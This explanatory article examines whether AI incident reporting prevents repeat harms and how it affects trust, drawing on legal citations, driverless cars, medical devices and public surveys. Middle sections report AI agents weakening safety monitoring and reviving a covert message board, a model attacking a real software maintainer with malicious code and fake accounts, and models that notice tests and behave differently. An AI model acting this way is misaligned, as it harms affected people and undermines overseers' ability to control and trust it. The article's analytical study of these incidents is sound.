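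The fall may be smaller than it looks, though, because old cases are still being added to the database. At the end of 2025 it held about 712 cases. It now holds 2,334, of which 1,390 are from 2026 and 944 are from earlier years. The total for those earlier years therefore seems to have grown by about a third after they ended. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 500, more than the first quarter's current count.

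Even a confirmed fall would not show that lawyers had learned from one another's mistakes. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models and tools were largely responsible for the apparent decline. Those tools may also have replaced obvious errors with subtler ones. Hicks describes research in which strong models dropped good arguments or relied on real decisions that other courts had since set aside. A judge can detect an invented case by searching for it, but might never notice that a brief left out a good argument.

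### Automated vehicles

Automated vehicles have the best data of the four records because crash reporting is mandatory. US companies reported 537 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. By that estimate, the crash rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

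The crash counts come from official filings, but the mileage is an estimate based partly on Waymo's public announcements. If the true mileage were 50% higher than estimated in 2024 and a third lower in 2025, the crash rate would have risen from about 6.3 to 8.2 instead of falling. Errors that large in opposite directions are unlikely, so the fall is probably real. The regulator also revised its reporting order in June 2025, so the reporting rules differed slightly between the two years.

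It is unclear whether reporting caused the improvement. The duty to report began in 2021 and covered every US company in both years, so there is no comparison group. Companies also had other strong reasons to improve. In 2018, before the duty existed, Uber suspended its self-driving operations immediately after one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian. Companies may also have lowered their crash rates by adding miles on easier roads.

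A crash rate includes crashes from new faults as well as old ones. Recalls are more useful for studying repeats because each one names a defect and a correction. In November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those violations came after Waymo updated its software to prevent them. Waymo issued a recall the next month. The district could count the repeats itself, so the evidence did not depend on Waymo noticing its own failures. In this case, reporting led to a correction, but the first correction did not stop the violations.

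By 30 November 2026, Waymo had issued two further recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. To find out whether recalls work, researchers would need to compare how often each defect occurs per million miles before and after the update. Public crash reports rarely describe the software's error in enough detail to do this.

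### AI medical devices

Medical devices have an older reporting system than driverless cars, but it provides less evidence about repeat harm. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, or about three per recalled device. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

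Three recalls of one device might mean that the manufacturer failed to correct a fault, or that the device had three unrelated faults. Some of the faults may not involve AI, such as a loose cable in an AI-enabled scanner. A recall can also be a sign that reporting works, because it removes a danger that might otherwise have continued.

Adverse-event reports don't show how often a program was used. The agency's database might contain ten reports that a program missed signs of a stroke, but not the number of scans the program read. Many errors never reach the database. If software marks a scan as normal and the radiologist agrees, the hospital may learn of the mistake only when the patient returns months later, and even then may not connect it with the software. Fewer reports could therefore mean that the software had improved, or that doctors had come to trust it more and were checking its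 results less often.

### The cases OpenAI published

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Taken at face value, these dates suggest that misbehavior fell sharply after June, as it would if corrections had worked.

Delays in finding incidents could produce the same pattern. In the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an automated-vehicle incident and its report. OpenAI has better access to its own logs than a journalist has, so its delay should be shorter, but a list from October would still be less complete for September than for May. Calculating a rate would also require the number of agent sessions in each month.

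The break-in at Hugging Face shows that knowing about a problem did not always prevent its return, even inside one company. The agents' message board was back within days of the July repair. The people leading that repair did not know that colleagues had spotted it in May. A legal duty to notify an authority might not have helped, since the company already had the information.

Two later cases are harder to classify. ABC News reports that on 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. These are repeats of the summer's incidents if the cause is "agents get around controls", but they may be new if it is "agents read too much into routine instructions". An analyst could make OpenAI's record look better or worse just by choosing how broadly to describe the cause.

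### What organisations say after AI harms

If companies regularly explained what they had changed after an incident, outsiders could at least check whether the changes worked. Richards and colleagues looked for such explanations among the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Editors had tagged responses for only 48 of them. On closer reading, almost all of these were reactions from victims, legislators and others, or comments that journalists had obtained from the companies. Only five reports were official responses that an organisation had volunteered.

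Those few responses promised improvement without explaining what the organisation had learned or would do differently. They concerned incidents such as a security robot colliding with a 16-month-old boy and Google's Gemini producing images of racially diverse Nazis. The finding is better evidence of poor sharing than of poor learning, because some companies may have made thorough corrections without disclosing them.

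Knowing which company was responsible was also not enough to bring a response. Incidents in which one company had both developed and deployed the system made up 45 per cent of the database but only 33 per cent of the incidents with tagged responses. Tentative evidence suggests that the victim matters more. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay insulted the public, but opened an official inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Outside pressure produced some of the clearer changes. Detroit's police tightened their rules on facial recognition, but only after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

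The study predates the long accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026, which describe specific corrections. These accounts are a clear improvement, but they come from two companies and mostly concern agents in tests rather than harm to people from chatbots and automated decisions.

### A replayed attack

Replaying an incident avoids the exposure problem because the investigators decide how many times to run it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity task with internet access and its cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

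It later recreated the scenario and ran it repeatedly (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less and said more often that they were being tested.

The last finding makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose a model attacks in 50 per cent of the runs it classifies as real and 10 per cent of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 20 per cent of runs as tests, it will attack in 42 per cent overall. If a newer model has the same tendencies but classifies 80 per cent of runs as tests, it will attack in only 18 per cent. The attack rate would fall by more than half, but the newer model would be just as dangerous in situations it classified as real.

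The bias could also understate the newer models' improvement, because a model might attack more freely in a test if it assumes that nobody can get hurt. Comparing only the runs in which neither model mentions a test would help, but a model can suspect a test without saying so. More realistic scenarios would reduce the suspicion, and monitoring could show whether the improvement also appears in real use. Until then, the replay is encouraging but weak evidence that Anthropic has corrected the behavior. It provides no evidence about whether other developers learned from the incident.

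### Defining a repeat-harm rate

A direct study would need a measure that none of these records provides:

repeat-harm rate = harmful events from causes that an earlier incident had revealed ÷ exposure in the same period

In the triage case, suppose hospitals used the chatbot for 2 million patients in the year after the March report, and six of those patients were injured because it underrated their chest pain. The injury rate would be 3 per million patients.

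Researchers would have to settle several details of this measure before they saw the results. They could treat a cause as revealed 30 days after the first report, which gives organisations time to act. They should define each cause, such as "underrates chest pain in older women", narrowly enough for an engineer to correct it. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count repeated failures. For this measure, each harmful event should count separately, because otherwise a fault that injured a hundred people would look no worse than one that injured two. The study should report separate rates for repeats at the same provider and at other providers, since only the rate at other providers shows whether lessons spread.

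The share of all incidents that are repeats is simpler to calculate but can mislead. If 30 of 100 incidents are repeats one year and 30 of 200 the next, the share halves even though the number of repeats hasn't changed.

A reporting law could also distort the measured rate of repeat harm. Better reporting reveals more causes, so more later events count as repeats, and a successful law might seem to increase repeat harm. To avoid this, reviewers could compile one list of causes from all the places in the study and apply it to each of them, without knowing which places had the law. The data on harmful events should again come from records that the law does not affect.

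### A study that could settle the question

Reporting laws start on different dates, so researchers could compare organisations already required to report with similar ones not yet covered, as earlier studies did with US breach notification laws. They would subtract the change in the uncovered group's repeat-harm rate from the change in the covered group's. If the rate fell from 8 to 5 per million uses in the covered group and from 7 to 6 in the uncovered group, the estimated effect of the law would be a reduction of 2 per million uses.

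Comparing US states would be a poor way to test whether incident reporting laws reduce repeat harm. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow in January 2027, but all three cover frontier developers that offer the same models in every state. A correction prompted by California's law would protect people in New York at the same time. The incidents these laws cover are also so rare that there would be very few to count.

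The EU's rules for high-risk systems offer a more promising test. They will probably apply from December 2027 to listed uses, such as patient triage, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Researchers could compare triage systems in the EU with similar ones elsewhere, choosing providers that sell in only one of the two markets so that corrections made for one do not reach the other. Systems already on the EU market when the rules take effect are largely exempt until someone substantially modifies them. They could serve as a second comparison group, but they would be older and might have more faults or better-known ones.

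The EU postponed these rules only weeks before their original start in August 2026, so many providers had probably already prepared for them. The baseline for a before-and-after comparison should therefore start well before August 2026, where records exist.

The study would also need roughly 400 repeat harms in each group before the law, and a similar number in the comparison group afterwards, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 25 per cent reduction. Each group alone would need more repeat harms than the total number of incidents the AI Incident Database recorded in 2025. Researchers would need access to hospital records, and providers would have to disclose how many patients their systems had assessed.

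If the rate did not fall, reporting may not work for AI, or the authorities may not have shared the lessons, since the AI Act does not require public notice of serious incidents. Sending routine lessons to hospitals in stages, in random order, would help distinguish these explanations. If repeat incidents fell earlier in the hospitals that received the lessons first, sharing the lessons would be the likely reason.

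## Does incident reporting make people trust AI systems?

Incident reporting can raise or lower people's trust in an AI system, and sometimes lower trust is the better result. If the triage chatbot underrates chest pain in older women, a nurse who reads about the March event is right to stop relying on the chatbot for those patients. A survey that measured only the nurse's trust would make the report look like a failure.

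### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill separates trust, which is a response, from trustworthiness, which is what the response should depend on. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she calls trustworthiness the more important of the two. She writes in *What we don't understand about trust* (2013) that "nobody sensible simply wants more trust", because sensible people want to trust what deserves it and mistrust what doesn't. In the talk behind that text, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she rejects the common aim of having more trust and suggests looking instead at whether someone is competent, honest and reliable.

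An incident report can give people reason to doubt an AI system's competence but trust its provider's honesty. When the triage provider warns hospitals about its chatbot, the hospitals should trust the chatbot less with older women, but may reasonably trust the provider more. A poll with a single question about trust in AI would not distinguish trust in the system from trust in its provider.

Suppose a hospital's chatbot ranks 1,000 patients and gets 20 wrong. The hospital could measure whether nurses' trust in the chatbot follows its reliability by counting how often they override it.

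| | Wrong rankings overridden (of 20) | Correct rankings overridden (of 980) | Rankings followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 4 | 10 | 986 |
| After a warning about chest pain in older women | 16 | 30 | 954 |
| After a warning that "the chatbot makes mistakes" | 10 | 490 | 500 |

Both warnings lower trust. With the specific warning, nurses catch four times as many errors but also make 20 more unnecessary overrides. With the vague warning, they override half of the chatbot's rankings, catch fewer errors than with the specific one, and waste time on 490 patients whom the chatbot had ranked correctly.

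### What people say would make them trust AI

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They randomly assigned each person to answer questions about generative AI, AI in health care, AI in human resources or AI in general. The full report, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), gives the share of people who would be more willing to trust a system under each of eight conditions.

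| Condition | Agree |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors the system's accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train employees to use it responsibly and safely | 84% |
| A human can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| The system adheres to international standards | 83% |
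| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party assures the system | 74% |

The list does not include incident reporting. The closest items are monitoring and clear accountability, but a person could want both without wanting to read about failures.

The figures are also weak evidence of which safeguard matters. Seven of the eight fall within four percentage points of one another, which suggests respondents were approving of safeguards in general. The questions did not ask anyone to choose between safeguards or use a real system. In the same survey, 83 per cent of respondents were unaware of any law or policy on AI in their own country. A reporting law can hardly reassure people who have never heard of it, unless they notice its results.

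Demand for safeguards seems to be growing. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the share of people who said such measures would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72 per cent that year to 80 per cent in 2024. KPMG, which sells assurance services, helped pay for the research, but the university team conducted it independently, and third-party assurance ranked last among the measures.

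The researchers also modelled which beliefs go together with trust. Belief that current safeguards are sufficient, combined with confidence in the institutions that develop and use AI, had a coefficient of 0.62, and concern about risks had a coefficient of −0.08. Coefficients further from zero mean a stronger link. People gave all their answers at a single time, so the model cannot show which belief came first. Someone who already trusts AI may assume that the law is adequate. Confidence that companies and governments will develop AI well is also close to trust in AI itself, which would strengthen the link whatever the safeguards achieved. The results therefore do not establish that publicising incidents would reduce trust only slightly, or that visible oversight would increase it a lot.

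Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, six points more than in December 2025, and 12 per cent wanted less. They most trusted independent experts outside government and the AI industry to regulate it. This is a reason not to conclude much from the low score for third-party assurance in the global survey, though the two results don't really conflict because the polls asked different questions.

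### What people do after an AI system fails

Unlike surveys of attitudes, experiments can show whether people change their behaviour. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants watched a statistical model, a person, both or neither make forecasts. In most of the studies, the forecasts were of how well business students would do, based on their applications. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's later forecasts or the person's.

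Participants who had seen the model at work, and so seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform the person. They seem to have forgiven a person's errors more easily than a machine's. By O'Neill's standard, seeing the errors made their trust worse, because they became less likely to choose the more accurate forecaster.

A list of incidents could have the same effect, since it contains only failures. A hospital that reads about 12 wrong rankings might go back to a paper system that makes 30 mistakes for the same number of patients, which nobody would publish. Reports would be less likely to mislead if they included the system's error rate, and preferably also the error rate of whatever people would use instead.

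*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Nurses may therefore keep more of their useful trust in the triage chatbot if a warning leaves them free to correct the ranking than if it only reports a fault.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to incident reporting. The participants saw the errors themselves instead of reading about them, the models were simple formulas, and nobody disclosed or corrected anything. People may also treat a fluent chatbot differently from a formula. Lawyers kept filing AI-invented citations for years after *Mata v. Avianca* made the danger widely known, which suggests too much trust rather than too little.

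Researchers could test the question more directly by giving some nurses a report of a real fault, others the same report with an explanation of how the fault was corrected, and a third group nothing. They would then count how many of the chatbot's wrong rankings and how many of its correct ones each group overrode. This measure could be added cheaply to a trial that sends safety lessons to hospitals in stages.

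### When hospitals tell patients about errors

Medical researchers have studied what happens when the organisation responsible for a mistake admits it. Mazor, Simon and colleagues, in *Health Plan Members' Views about Disclosure of Medical Errors* (2004), sent questionnaires to members of a health plan in New England, and nearly a thousand replied. Each read an imaginary case in which a doctor made an error and either did or did not fully disclose it. Full disclosure increased trust and satisfaction, and made people less likely to say they would change doctors.

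All the readers knew about the error, though, so the study compares an honest doctor with an evasive one after the patient has found out. It does not compare disclosure with successful concealment, where the patient never learns of the mistake and keeps trusting the doctor. But an AI company that knows of an incident nobody else has noticed has to choose between disclosing it and trying to conceal it. Disclosure may well reduce trust in the company and still leave it better off than if a journalist found the incident first. The public does not face this dilemma, because people don't benefit from trusting a company only because it hid an incident from them.

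In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75.

The fall in malpractice claims is encouraging for companies whose lawyers advise silence, but it is evidence about litigation, not trust. Patients may have sued less because the hospital had already paid them, whether or not they trusted it. The study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during the later years. The programme also depended on the hospital knowing who its patients were, being able to talk to them and having money to offer. The provider of a free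 chatbot often has no such relationship with the person its product harmed, and a public report gives that person neither an apology nor compensation.

### Candour or publicity

Confidential reports are probably more candid, but people who never see them cannot use them to decide which developers to trust. New York exempts developers' reports from its public-records law. California will publish anonymised annual summaries, which will help only a little. Suppose four developers report incidents, three promptly and one after months of delay. Readers of an anonymised summary can't tell which developer was late, so they can only trust all four a little less.

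Publishing more information does not automatically build trust. In the 2002 lecture *Trust and Transparency*, O'Neill argues that transparency can improve trust but can also create more ways to deceive the public. A company can publish a true statement that misleads readers.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a mild example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed how close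 the estimate was to two.

### An outside reader of withheld material

METR could make that comparison because Anthropic had let it read the private version. This is a compromise between secrecy and publication, in which an outsider reads what the public cannot and publishes a judgment. A risk report covers dangers in general rather than particular incidents, but the same arrangement could work for incident reports.

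An appendix to the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's monitoring of internal use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They assessed whether Anthropic was right that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

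Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

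The middle course is meant for findings like that last one. Someone who had read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, and the finding lets them lower that trust without seeing the examples. They can adjust only roughly, because they do not learn which kinds of behaviour the monitoring might miss or whether a different company does better.

In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's own document, and they describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They did not test Anthropic's monitors, whereas METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's during a three-week exercise. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. Even so, a company's right to block publication weakens all such reviews, including favourable ones, unless the public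 would hear about the blocked ones.

METR's record suggests that it reviews reports critically. In reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but concluded that the company's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

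SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. Some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR itself disclosed the social ties and the shared building, which is evidence of its honesty but does not remove the conflict of interest.

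The objection about access became more pressing in November. Evaluators had far more than a single document to work with for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with staff and more than eleven weeks at the company, by a team equal to two and a half full-time people. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the work, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution. Anthropic then redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

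METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Greater access made METR's judgment better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) objects to basing safety standards on opaque judgment. An accountant can audit private books because settled rules define what the books should contain. But there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so two capable reviewers could read the same withheld evidence and disagree, and outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

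The objection is weaker for many incidents. A reviewer can check records to see whether a company told the affected party within three days, kept the logs and tested its fix on new cases. A reviewer with access to confidential incident reports could publish these findings for each named company and leave out the engineers' candid accounts of what went wrong. A hospital choosing between two triage chatbots would then have a reason to trust one provider more than the other.
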